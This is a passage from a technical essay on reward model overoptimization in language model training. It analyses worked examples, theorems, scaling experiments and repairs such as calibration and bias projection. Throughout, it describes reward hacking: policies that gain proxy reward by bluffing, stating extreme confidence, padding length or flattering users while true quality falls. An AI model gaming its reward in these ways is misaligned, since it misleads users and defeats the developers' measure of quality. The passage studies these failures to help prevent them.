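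Halving the bias to 0.25 moves the peak to t = 20 and raises the peak gain to 10. In general, a bias of b puts the peak at t = 1/(0.8b²), with a gain of 1/(1.6b²), so each halving of the bias quadruples both. A bias of 0.05 would allow a gain of 250, but the gain eventually declines for any nonzero bias.

Even with zero bias, this reward model would be imperfect because it would score quality alone and ignore the harm done by extreme confidence. That error is harmless here because optimizing the model's score does not push the policy to change its confidence. So in this example, a reward model can differ from the true reward and still be safe to optimize, provided it does not reward movement in a harmful direction.

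Tests on the base policy's responses would barely distinguish these reward models. The correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy is 0.78 with a bias of 0.5, 0.84 with a bias of 0.25, and 0.87 with no bias. But the highest gain rises from 2.5 to 10 when the bias falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and it has no limit when there is no bias.

The decline depends on both a reward for confidence and harm that grows as confidence rises. If users didn't care about confidence, the true gain would be t at every level of optimization. The bias would still reduce the quality gained for the same KL divergence by about 11%, but it would never make the responses worse. If quality had an upper limit, as is more realistic, the decline would come sooner, because confidence would keep rising after quality could no longer improve.

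The example also qualifies a claim by Monteiro Paes and colleagues that the loss from using a proxy grows exponentially with the size of the error and with 1/β. The weights do grow exponentially, but Z rescales them, so the loss need not grow as fast. At t = 5, training on the true reward would gain 5.3 instead of 2.5. As t rises further, the shortfall grows roughly as t², which is still damaging but much slower than exponential growth.

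### Whether a decline must come

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem about how the true reward changes with optimization under best-of-n sampling and several related methods. According to the theorem, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once, so it may improve steadily, improve and then decline, decline and then improve, or decline from the start. Because steady improvement is possible, the theorem does not prove that the true reward inevitably declines under aggressive optimization, although Monteiro Paes and colleagues cite it as proof of this.

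The theorem is also too broad as stated, because it allows the true reward to be any bounded, non-negative function of the proxy's ranking. Let u be a response's rank by proxy reward, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and let the average true reward at rank u be 1 + u − 2u²⁰ + u²⁰⁰. The average true reward is then 1.41 for a single draw, 1.50 for the best of 3 by proxy reward, 0.66 for the best of 100, and 0.93 for the best of 2,000, so it rises, falls, and rises again. The theorem does hold if the average true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy reward rises, which is plausible for many reward models but needs checking. Without that condition, a developer who sees the true reward start to fall can't be sure that it will keep falling.

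The mathematics shows the conditions under which a decline will occur, but does not by itself make one inevitable. Experiments are needed to find out how often reward models meet those conditions.

### The measured rise and fall

In their classic 2022 experiments, Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters, because human judgments were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed. This gold reward model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of those labels, optimized policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

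Two simple curves described the gold reward. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for constants fitted to the data, they are

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

Both curves rise at first and eventually fall. The worked example above follows the best-of-n curve exactly, with a = 1.26 and b = 0.16. In that example, b comes entirely from the bias and would be zero without it. Gao and colleagues similarly attribute most of b to responses unlike the training data, where trends the reward model learned no longer hold. They attribute the reduced initial slope to noise that makes optimization less effective without reversing its effect.

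The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data on up to 1,000 samples. When they later ran the experiment with 60,000 samples, the curve predicted the result well.

A riddle from the experiment, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", illustrates selection by a flawed score. With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the highest-scoring of 10 responses was "A sponge", which had a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The highest-scoring of 100 was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. At 30,000 samples, the proxy selected a description of a pothole, which had a gold reward of 0.55. Results for single questions are this erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions. The gold model is also imperfect, since it scored the pothole description above "A sponge", the correct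 answer.

Larger proxies did better. The constant b shrank smoothly as the number of parameters grew, much as it shrinks with a smaller bias in the worked example. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to the gold reward, while training on four times as many comparisons raised it substantially.

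Policy size had little effect on overoptimization. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. This evidence is thin because only two sizes were tested. Gao and colleagues also warn that the curves may not hold for policies that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which theirs could not do.

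The KL penalty raised the proxy reward that policies reached at a given KL divergence, but it helped the gold reward no more than stopping early would have. This fits the derivation, in which the penalized optimum has the highest proxy reward possible for its KL divergence. The objective does not require the gold reward to rise with the proxy reward.

KL divergence is also a poor way to compare optimization methods. Reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n sampling, both to reach the peak and to pass it. When the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more similar, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. Monteiro Paes and colleagues later compared several methods with the theoretical optimum on summarization and safety tasks. Best-of-n came close to the highest proxy reward possible at each KL divergence,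 while two common reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, fell well short. The reweighting formula is therefore an idealization of real training. A run that falls short of it has used more KL divergence to reach the same proxy reward, but that is no reason to think it has exploited fewer errors.

Doing without a separate reward model does not avoid the problem. Solving the reweighting formula for the reward gives

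$$r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_r(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula, which depends only on differences between rewards, so Z cancels. Developers can then fit the policy to the comparisons directly, and the policy serves as its own reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts with DPO and two related methods, using seven values of β. GPT-4 judged the summaries against those in the dataset. The win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence grew, and the curve that Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning fitted them well. Runs with a loose KL limit did best after only a quarter of the training data and then got worse.

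Weaker models relied more on length, a simple feature, and correcting for length did not stop the decline. The decline was common over the range tested, but the largest model showed little or no overoptimization with IPO, one of the three methods. IPO aims for a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected responses instead of an ever larger one.

### How much optimization the data can support

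Since more comparisons give a better reward model, developers might hope to buy their way out. Aouad and colleagues worked out the price. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of all possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a fraction p of the responses relevant, the developers have M comparisons, and the policy may move at most K nats from the base policy. Whatever method the developers use, the average gain in true reward is then at most

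$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The bound combines two limits. The first is that a policy that moves K nats can raise the average of a normally distributed reward by at most σ√(2K), even if it knows every reward exactly. The second comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, about 2pM of them relevant to a given prompt, and contain no information about any other response. At best, the policy picks the top response among those 2pM. The highest of n normal draws grows very slowly with n. It averages 1.8 standard deviations above the mean for 16 draws and 3.2 for 1,000, and this average is never more than √(2 ln n). Aouad and colleagues construct a dataset and a reward model that come within a constant factor of the bound, so it can't be much too pessimistic for this setting.

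The two limits meet when K is about log(pM). A smaller K leaves some of the data's value unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization. Because the useful K grows only logarithmically with the number of comparisons, each additional nat requires e (about 2.7) times as many comparisons, and ten more nats require 22,000 times as many. If every response is relevant to every prompt, 1,000 comparisons allow a reward gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations, and a million allow 5.4. Doubling the 3.9 limit would take about eight trillion comparisons.

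To test the relationship, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on different numbers of comparisons (M), from 600 to 300,000. They then recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached with up to 8,192 responses for each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80% for a curve in √M and 57% for a straight line in M.

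These results leave little doubt that returns diminish steeply, but the exact form is less certain. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on log M without the square root explained 99.0%, and a statistical test could not distinguish it from the square-root curve. Over this range, log M only goes from 6.4 to 12.6, where its square root is nearly a straight line. The tests favored the square root for the two larger proxies. The proxies must also have generalized from similar responses, because none of the responses to the new prompts had appeared in a comparison. The theoretical model leaves out this generalization because it treats rewards as independent.

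In the main experiments, each label marked the response that the gold model scored higher, with no noise and no human raters. The limit therefore comes from the finite number of comparisons and would remain if every rater were perfect. In a separate test, the researchers randomly changed a third of the labels, and the peak still followed roughly the same curve.

Finite data explain why the gains stop, but not why the true reward then falls. The best reward model in the theory gives each response its expected true reward given the data, so a response about which the comparisons reveal nothing gets an average score. A policy optimized against this model reaches a plateau and stays there, however large K becomes. For the true reward to fall, the reward model must give high scores to responses that don't deserve them, as it does with confident ones in the worked example. The decline that Gao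 and colleagues measured requires a reward model that overrates unfamiliar responses.

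## What calibration guarantees and what it leaves open

The third premise of the argument is that calibrating a reward model that overrates some responses doesn't remove the bias. "Calibration" can mean several things, and the premise is easier to defend for some meanings than for others.

### Three kinds of calibration

The weakest kind is preference calibration, in which people's choices match the odds that the Bradley-Terry formula predicts from the scores.

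Score calibration requires that responses with the same score have an average true reward equal to that score. For example, the responses that score 1 should have an average true reward of 1.

Subgroup calibration requires the score to match the average true reward separately for every prompt and every kind of response. Long answers with a score of 1 should have an average true reward of 1, and so should short answers, confident answers and answers to medical questions.

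A reward model can have both preference calibration and score calibration and still be useless. Suppose it gives every response the same score, equal to the average true reward. It predicts a 50% chance of winning for each response in a pair, and if the order within each pair is random, the first response does win half the time. Its score also matches the average true reward of the responses that get it. Both kinds of calibration rule out scores that are too high on average, but they don't require the model to distinguish good responses from bad ones.

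### Rescaling the scores

The simplest way to calibrate a reward model is to pass its scores through an increasing function, for example by halving them. This keeps the ranking of responses the same, so best-of-n still picks the same response.

With a KL penalty, rescaling the scores does change the policy, because doubling them has the same effect as halving β. In the worked example with quality and confidence, a β of 0.2 gave the largest possible gain in true reward, 2.5 points. If the developer doubles the scores and leaves β at 0.2, the gain drops to zero. *Reward Bias Substitution* points out that tests of ranking accuracy cannot detect this, because both versions of the reward model rank every pair the same way. But multiplying the scores by a constant only moves the policy along the same curve, and the developer could reach the same point by adjusting β.

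*InfAlign* uses a stronger rescaling. For each training prompt, it draws 100 responses from the base policy and replaces a response's score with the fraction of those 100 that it beats. The calibrated score is therefore a rank, computed without the true reward. A response that beats all 100 gets a 1, whether it wins narrowly or by ten points, so an extreme score gets no extra weight. With exact ranks and a β of 0.01, the weakest penalty in the experiments, the optimal policy behaves much like best-of-100. In the worked example, its average score would be about 2.8, while the true reward peaks at an average score of 6.25.

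In the experiments, training on these ranks gave better win rates than other methods at the same KL divergence on helpfulness and harmlessness, and similar win rates on summarization. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same datasets, so it may share some of the smaller model's biases. These ranks probably reduce reward hacking, but they do so by constraining the policy and don't change how the reward model orders the responses.

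The calibrated models did better in *InfAlign*'s test with the false cue "Sure", which is puzzling because turning scores into ranks cannot change which of two responses to the same prompt wins, except by creating ties. The improvement must come from something else, such as a difference in how the team trained the calibrated models, but the paper does not explain it. The researchers also measured only the reward models' accuracy and did not train a policy against them. The test is therefore weak evidence that calibration reduces reward hacking.

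### Why calibrated scores would prevent overoptimization

The strongest argument for calibration starts from the fact that best-of-n and the exact KL optimum both multiply a response's base probability by a factor w that depends only on its score s. For the KL optimum, w(s) is exp(s/β)/Z. For best-of-n, it is $nF(s)^{n-1}$, where F(s) is the fraction of the base policy's responses that score below s. The exponent is n − 1 because the other n − 1 responses must all score lower for this one to be selected.

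Let m(s) be the average true reward of the base policy's responses that score s. Responses with the same score get the same factor, so it makes no difference whether their true rewards are averaged before or after the reweighting. The average true reward after optimization is therefore

$$E_{\pi}[r^*] = E_{\pi_0}[w(S)\,r^*] = E_{\pi_0}[w(S)\,m(S)]$$

where S is the score of a response drawn from the base policy. The whole effect of optimization on the true reward depends on the curve m and on how the base policy's scores are distributed.

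Suppose the reward model has score calibration on each prompt, so that m(s) = s. The right-hand side is then the average proxy reward of the optimized policy, and proxy and true reward agree at every level of optimization. To see that both keep rising, write t for 1/β. As t increases, the average true reward changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,E_t[m(S)] = \mathrm{Cov}_t(m(S),\,S)$$

where the subscript t refers to the policy at that level of optimization. When m(s) = s, this covariance is the variance of the scores, which is never negative. There is no overoptimization at all.

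A condition weaker than calibration is enough, because the covariance can't be negative as long as m never decreases. A reward model can therefore have badly scaled scores and still be safe to optimize if the average true reward never falls as the score rises. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a matching result for best-of-n in *Whether or Where?*. As n grows, the true reward can change direction no more often than m does, so it can decline only if m declines somewhere.

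This argument seriously challenges the premise because it rules out a decline even if the reward model has any number of biases toward length, tone or confidence, provided that the biases balance out at each score.

### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts studied the same problem long before language models. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that choosing the option with the highest estimated value leads to disappointment even when every estimate is unbiased. Suppose a company compares three projects that are all worth exactly 0, and its estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so on average the company expects 0.85 and gets 0.

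Their remedy is Bayesian. The company starts with a prior, a distribution of how much such projects are worth, and combines it with the estimates to get the average value of each project given all the evidence. It then ranks the projects by these averages. Because the choice depends only on the evidence, which the averages already take into account, choosing the highest one no longer produces disappointment on average.

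If the noise in a reward model's scores has the same variance for every response, the Bayesian correction only rescales the scores. In the earlier example where quality and noise varied equally, the best of 16 responses had a proxy reward of 2.5 and a true reward of 1.25. The correction halves every score, which makes that response's score accurate, but the same response is still selected.

The correction can change which response is chosen when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose true rewards have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A familiar kind of response scores 3 with a noise variance of 0.25, and an unfamiliar kind scores 4 with a noise variance of 3. The corrected scores are 3 × 1/1.25 = 2.4 and 4 × 1/4 = 1, so the familiar response now ranks higher.

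Without such a correction, best-of-n can do worse than random selection when the noise is larger for worse responses. Gui and colleagues simulated this with true rewards between −1.7 and 1.7, averaging 0. Even though the noise was normally distributed, best-of-n with up to 512 responses ended up below random selection in the worst case, because most of the extreme scores belonged to bad responses. In one of the settings where the true reward declined, the scores still ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly.

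The full Bayesian remedy gives a stronger guarantee than score calibration. Score calibration averages over the responses that share a score, while a Bayesian reward model averages over the possible true rewards of a single response, given the comparisons. For any policy trained on such a model, the expected true reward equals the proxy reward, even for responses unlike any in the data. The best reward model in the theory of Aouad and colleagues is Bayesian in this sense, which is why the true reward of policies trained on it levels off and never declines.

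But the guarantee holds only if the prior is right. The developer would need to know how human judgments are distributed over kinds of responses nobody has judged. Ordinary training fits one network to the comparisons and doesn't average over the alternatives, so nothing forces the network's scores for unfamiliar responses toward the average.

### Scores that no test reaches

The curve m has to keep rising up to the highest scores that the policy reaches, and these may be far beyond any score in the test data. The worked example shows how far. There, a response with quality q and confidence c has a proxy reward of q + 0.5c and a true reward of q − 0.4c². Among responses with a proxy reward of s, the average quality is 0.8s and the average confidence is 0.4s. Confidence also varies around that average with a variance of 0.8, so the average of c² is 0.16s² + 0.8. This gives

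$$m(s) = 0.8s - 0.4\,(0.16s^2 + 0.8) = 0.8s - 0.064s^2 - 0.32$$

The curve rises until s = 6.25 and then turns down. The scores have a standard deviation of 1.12, so the turn is about 5.6 standard deviations above the mean. Only about one response in 90 million scores higher, and a test on a million responses would have roughly a 1% chance of including one. But by the time the true reward peaks, half of the optimized policy's responses score above 6.25.

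The slope of m falls from 0.8 at a score of 0 to 0.34 at 3.6, about the highest score among 1,000 test responses. With enough labels, a careful developer could fit a curve to this flattening and predict where m would start to fall. But the prediction would be right only because m is quadratic everywhere in this example. With another reward model, m could follow the same curve up to a score of 5 and then drop sharply or keep rising, and the test data would look the same.

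*Reward Bias Substitution* describes a related shortcut, in which the developer estimates the result of training in advance by reweighting test responses from the base policy with exp(s/β). This estimate also becomes unreliable when the optimized policy concentrates on responses that the base policy rarely produces.

Suppose the developer did know the whole curve and replaced each score s with m(s). The new scores would be perfectly calibrated, and optimization would push the policy toward a score of 6.25 on the old scale and no further. The gain in true reward would level off at 2.58 points instead of eventually falling. However, the original reward model already allows a gain of 2.5 if the developer stops optimizing at the right moment, so perfect calibration does little more than stop the policy in time. The calibrated model still can't distinguish quality from confidence, and the policy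 still ends up with an average confidence of 2.5, when 0 is best for users.

Developers can also tune the strength of optimization directly. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) use a small set of prompts with known true rewards to adjust the weights given to the base model and to one or more reward models. A reward model can get a negative weight if its scores tend to fall as the true reward rises. They report less reward hacking on questions about images and on mathematics problems. In the worked example, this kind of tuning would find a value of β close to the best one without changing the reward model.

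For best-of-n, Gui and colleagues calculate that if the curve is wrong only in the top fraction δ of scores, the average true reward changes by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ times the full range of the true reward. A flaw in the top 0.1% can shift the result by at most 1.6% of that range for best-of-16, but by up to 63% for best-of-1,000. A developer who has tested 16 responses per prompt therefore knows little about what will happen with 1,000.

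In their simulations, for example, they added different kinds of heavy-tailed noise to a bounded true reward. Such noise must eventually undo the whole gain in true reward. The true reward began to fall before 512 responses with the heaviest tails, but with the mildest it was still rising at 512, so anyone who stopped there would have thought the reward model was safe.

Real reward models did better than these examples might suggest. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 responses to each prompt, on mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and instruction following. Declines were rare, and all were in programming. In another experiment, four reward models selected from up to 256 answers to mathematics problems, and none showed a clear decline when given both the question and the answer. One model did decline when given only the answers to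 a set of harder problems. The share of its selections that were correct peaked at four responses and had fallen by 6 percentage points at 256.

So on tasks with checkable answers, m usually keeps rising under moderate selection. This supports the case for calibration in ordinary best-of-n sampling. The case is weaker for reinforcement learning, which applies much stronger selection, and for open-ended tasks, where developers depend most on learned reward models.

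### Different responses with the same score

Even a perfect calibration curve shows only the average true reward at each score, and that average can change when training changes the mix of responses. Suppose 90% of the base policy's responses with a score of 1 are honest answers with a true reward of 1.2, and the other 10% are bluffs with a true reward of −0.8. Their average true reward is 0.9 × 1.2 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 1, so the reward model is calibrated at that score. If training raises the share of bluffs to 80%, the average true reward at the same score falls to −0.4.

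The exact KL optimum multiplies the probabilities of honest answers and bluffs with the same score by the same factor, so bluffs remain 10% of the responses that score 1. A network in training may be unable to do this, because it would need to predict which honest answers will succeed.

Suppose half of the policy's honest attempts succeed, with a score of 1 and a true reward of 1.2, and the other half fail, with a score and a true reward of 0. Bluffs always score 1. If the base policy bluffs in one response out of 19, the other 18 are nine successful honest attempts and nine failed ones. Bluffs are then 10% of the responses that score 1, and the reward model is calibrated at both scores.

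The policy can't make its honest attempts succeed more often, but it can raise its proxy reward by bluffing more. If it learns to bluff two thirds of the time, its average proxy reward rises from 0.53 to 0.83, and its average true reward falls from 0.53 to −0.33. Bluffs now make up 80% of its responses with a score of 1. Training against the reward model led to reward hacking even though the model was perfectly calibrated on the base policy. Best-of-n avoids this problem because it selects among finished answers and can keep the honest attempts that happened to succeed.

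Subgroup calibration would prevent it too. If the scores matched the true reward separately for honest answers and for bluffs, the bluffs would score −0.8 on average and the policy would gain nothing from them. But someone has to think of bluffs as a category, recognize them reliably and measure their true reward. The same work is needed for every other category, and twenty yes-or-no features define about a million of them. Collecting 100 trusted labels for each would take 100 million labels.

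In the extreme case where every subgroup contains a single response, calibration means that every score is correct, so the third premise is false. But achieving this is the same task as building a reward model without errors, so it does not help a developer. For any coarser kind of calibration, the premise holds in the sense that some bias can remain within the subgroups. Whether that bias does harm depends on whether training changes the mix of responses within them.

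### Averages that hide what happens on each prompt

Developers often calibrate a reward model on responses pooled across many prompts, but the derivation requires calibration on each prompt, because a policy chooses among responses to the same prompt. A model that is calibrated on the pooled responses can still be badly miscalibrated on individual prompts. In the following example, the base policy answers an easy prompt and a hard prompt equally often.

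| | Score of 1 | Score of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt | 90% of responses, true reward 1.2 | 10% of responses, true reward 1.8 |
| Hard prompt | 10% of responses, true reward −0.8 | 90% of responses, true reward −0.2 |
| Average true reward over both prompts | 1 | 0 |

The pooled scores are perfectly calibrated, but on each prompt the higher-scoring response is worse by 0.6 points. The score mostly reflects how easy the prompt is, which the policy cannot change. If the policy learns to give only responses that score 1, the average proxy reward rises from 0.5 to 1 while the average true reward falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

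In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) correct reward scores for length bias. They assume that a reward model's score is the sum of a calibrated score and a bonus that depends only on the response's length. They estimate the bonus at each length from the average score of responses with similar lengths, then subtract it. Unlike rescaling, this can change which of two responses scores higher. The method needs no new labels or training, and correcting 300,000 scores takes about 30 seconds on one processor.

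The method assumes that true quality does not depend on length. When quality does depend on length, the subtraction removes real information. In the earlier example where every useful fact took 50 words, 200-word responses scored 4 on average and 100-word responses scored 2. Subtracting these averages would leave every response in the data with a score of zero.

Real data are less extreme, and Huang and colleagues report benefits. Across 33 reward models, length calibration raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by an average of 3.11 percentage points. The changes ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 9. The simpler method of subtracting a fixed penalty for each character gained 2.18 points. When they used eight reward models to rank 184 language models, calibration brought the rankings closer to those of GPT-4 and of people. They also trained policies on preferences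 labeled with calibrated scores. These policies did better in comparisons that control for length, in all four combinations of language model and reward model.

*Reward Bias Substitution* re-evaluated the method on the five reward models that *One Bias After Another* had tested. For each prompt, the researchers drew 64 responses from a small Llama model and let the reward model select one. When they pooled the responses to AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, calibration reduced the average absolute correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, where the selection takes place, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the correlation within prompts rose from 0.076 to 0.096.

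| Reward model | General instructions, before | General instructions, after | Mathematics, before | Mathematics, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.297 | 0.015 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 0.030 | 0.146 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.022 | 0.112 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | −0.005 | 0.134 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | −0.024 | 0.074 |

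These correlations within prompts show large differences between models that are not visible in the averages. Calibration worked well on the old DeBERTa model, which had a strong bias toward long answers on both sets of prompts. The newer models had little length bias within prompts before calibration, and subtracting the pooled trend often gave them a new bias. On general instructions, the three Skywork models went from favoring longer answers to favoring shorter ones. On mathematics, all four newer models ended up with a stronger preference for long answers than any of them had before.

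Calibration had a mostly small effect on the quality of the selected responses. On general instructions, the calibrated versions won between 48.2% and 51.2% of comparisons with the originals after controlling for length. Two were significantly worse than the original and three were equal or slightly better. In mathematics, the AllenAI model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%, and no other model's accuracy changed by more than 0.6 points.

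In the later study, the researchers used the standard calibration strength instead of tuning it for each model. Huang and colleagues had found that a stronger setting worked best on RewardBench, so the results don't show the method's best performance. The two studies are also easier to reconcile because Huang and colleagues found that calibration helped strongly biased reward models most, and most of the models in the later study had little length bias left to remove. Length calibration is a reasonable repair for a reward model with a large, known length bias. However, a pooled correlation near zero is no evidence that the repair worked on each prompt. Even when it does, the policy may exploit a different bias instead.

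### Calibrating to biased labels

So far we have assumed that the developer can measure the true reward. In practice, developers usually calibrate against human choices, and a reward model that matches biased choices perfectly will reproduce the bias. In the earlier example with raters under strain, the reward model had perfect preference calibration, and calibrating it more carefully to the same labels would have preserved its bias toward comforting responses.

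Confidence is a likely case. *Reward Bias Substitution* collects evidence that human raters mark down expressions of uncertainty and notice fewer factual errors when an answer sounds assertive. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models favor confidence regardless of quality. They added a stated confidence score from 0 to 10 to each response in RewardBench, then compared high- and low-confidence versions of the same answer.

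ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3, scored the high-confidence version of an answer higher in 2,884 of 2,973 comparisons when the answer was good and in 2,598 of 2,972 when it was bad. When the researchers gave the good answers low confidence and the bad ones high confidence, the share of pairs in which ArmoRM scored the good answer higher fell from 92% to 41%. A second model, trained with direct preference optimization, also favored high confidence, but only in about 60% of comparisons.

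Leng and colleagues propose two repairs. One trains the reward model further on artificial pairs, so that it favors high confidence after answers that people preferred and low confidence after answers that they rejected. The other leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward during training. It scores the answer without the stated confidence, compares that score with a running average of recent scores, and adds

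$$2 \times (\text{score} - \text{running average}) \times (\text{confidence} - 0.5)$$

with confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer that scores one point above the average gains 0.8 points if the policy states a confidence of 0.9, and an answer one point below the average loses 0.8. Both repairs reduced the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy and kept accuracy at about the level of ordinary training, or above it. On GSM8K, the first repair cut the average gap by 6.4 percentage points for a Llama model and raised accuracy by 2.7 points.

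Both repairs are improvements, and neither requires knowing which answers are correct. They are limited for the same reason, since they judge answers only by the existing preferences or scores. If the reward model gives a popular misconception an above-average score, the second repair gives the policy extra reward for stating it with confidence.

Using the correct answers would avoid that. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a penalty equal to the gap between the policy's confidence in its answer and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. But this penalty would encourage overconfidence. If a policy is right 70% of the time, its average penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 when its confidence is 0.7, but only 0.3 when it is always certain. Squaring the gap would fix this, since the average penalty would then be 0.21 at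 a confidence of 0.7 and still 0.3 at certainty. Either version requires someone to know whether the answer is right, and most open-ended tasks have no correctness labels.

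## Making one reward model more robust

A developer who can't measure correctness may still know some of a reward model's faults, such as overrating long or confident answers. Developers try to correct these faults before training a policy on the reward model by subtracting the bias from its scores, limiting extreme scores, or training it on altered responses. The fourth premise of the argument is that some bias remains after all such repairs.

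### Subtracting a feature

The most direct repair estimates how many points a feature adds to the score and takes them away. The developer scores a set of test responses, measures features φ₁ to φ_K of each one, such as its length and its stated confidence, and fits a linear regression of the score on those features. If $g_i$ is the coefficient of feature i, the repaired score is

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - g_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

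Suppose that, in the regression, every 100 words add 0.3 points, other things equal. The repair, called projection, subtracts this length effect from each score. A 400-word answer then drops from 2.0 to 0.8 and a 200-word answer from 1.7 to 1.1, so the shorter answer now ranks first. *Reward Bias Substitution* includes a proof that rerunning the regression on the repaired scores gives a coefficient of exactly zero for length and leaves the other coefficients unchanged.

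Projection completely removes the bias in the earlier example, where the proxy reward was quality plus half of confidence. Because confidence was independent of quality, the regression recovers the coefficient of 0.5, subtracting the confidence term leaves only quality, and optimization never lowers the true reward. A single reward model can therefore fully eliminate systematic bias and reward hacking if its only bias is known, measurable, linear and unrelated to quality.

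Many features are hard to measure in text, so some researchers remove them inside the network instead. A reward model's last layer computes the score as w·h + b, where h is a long vector that represents the response, w is a vector of weights and b is a constant. *One Bias After Another* finds the direction for length by comparing the average h of long and short responses to the same prompts, then removes that direction from h by projection. *Reward Bias Substitution* tested this repair on the same five reward models as the length calibration, and the repair did better than the calibration. The average absolute correlation between length and score within prompts fell from 0.103 to about 0.035 on general instructions. After controlling for length, the repaired model's selections won 51.5% to 54.4% of comparisons with the original's for four of the models, but only 46.2% for the AllenAI model.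 Accuracy on mathematics rose by 3.6 points for the old DeBERTa model and hardly changed for the others.

### Choosing what to subtract

Projection usually requires the developer to name the bias in advance. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a list of suspected biases, including length, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emoji use, and uses the data to determine which ones to remove. An encoder first learns to compute a number z for each attribute from h. It is trained on natural differences between responses, such as word counts, and on controlled rewrites, such as a lengthened and a shortened version of the same answer.

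The next step is to compute the covariance C between h and z, and edit the weights:

$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w \cdot C}{C \cdot C}\,C$$

Because the score is linear in h, its covariance with the attribute is w·C. When λ is 1, w′·C equals zero, so the edited score is uncorrelated with the attribute on the data used to compute C. The researchers choose λ separately for each attribute to change the scores as much as possible without reducing accuracy on ordinary preferences by more than a fixed amount.

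For a new dataset, the method ranks the attributes by how strongly the original score varies with them and by how much each edit would change the scores, then applies the top few edits. It does not require knowing which responses people preferred in the new dataset. In 89% of trials, 100 examples were enough to reproduce the choice made on the full data.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on five reward models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Average accuracy rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench-Hard and from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench, two tests of resistance to superficial features. The largest gain, from 32.8% to 50.8%, came on a set of human preferences where style conflicts with the preferred answer. That average is still close to chance, and three of the five models still picked the wrong response more than half the time.

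They also trained two policies against one of the reward models, Mistral-7B, before and after the edit. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of the results from 1 to 10.

| Policy | Training reward | Quality | Unnecessary verbosity | Sycophancy | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (before training) | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
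| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None (before training) | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

This is good evidence that repairing a single reward model can reduce reward hacking. Both policies became wordier and more sycophantic when trained with the original rewards. With the edited rewards, both ended up less sycophantic than they began, and quality was the same or better, though the Qwen policy still became slightly wordier. Mistral-7B was also a favorable case, because it gained more from the edit than any other model on two of the three tests and came second on the third. The main results for the trained policies also don't include factual accuracy or stated confidence, both of which matter below.

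The best edits differed across datasets and reward models, and always removing the same attribute worked less well. That is a reason for caution in policy training, because the best edit may change as the policy learns and its responses change.

### Restraining extreme scores

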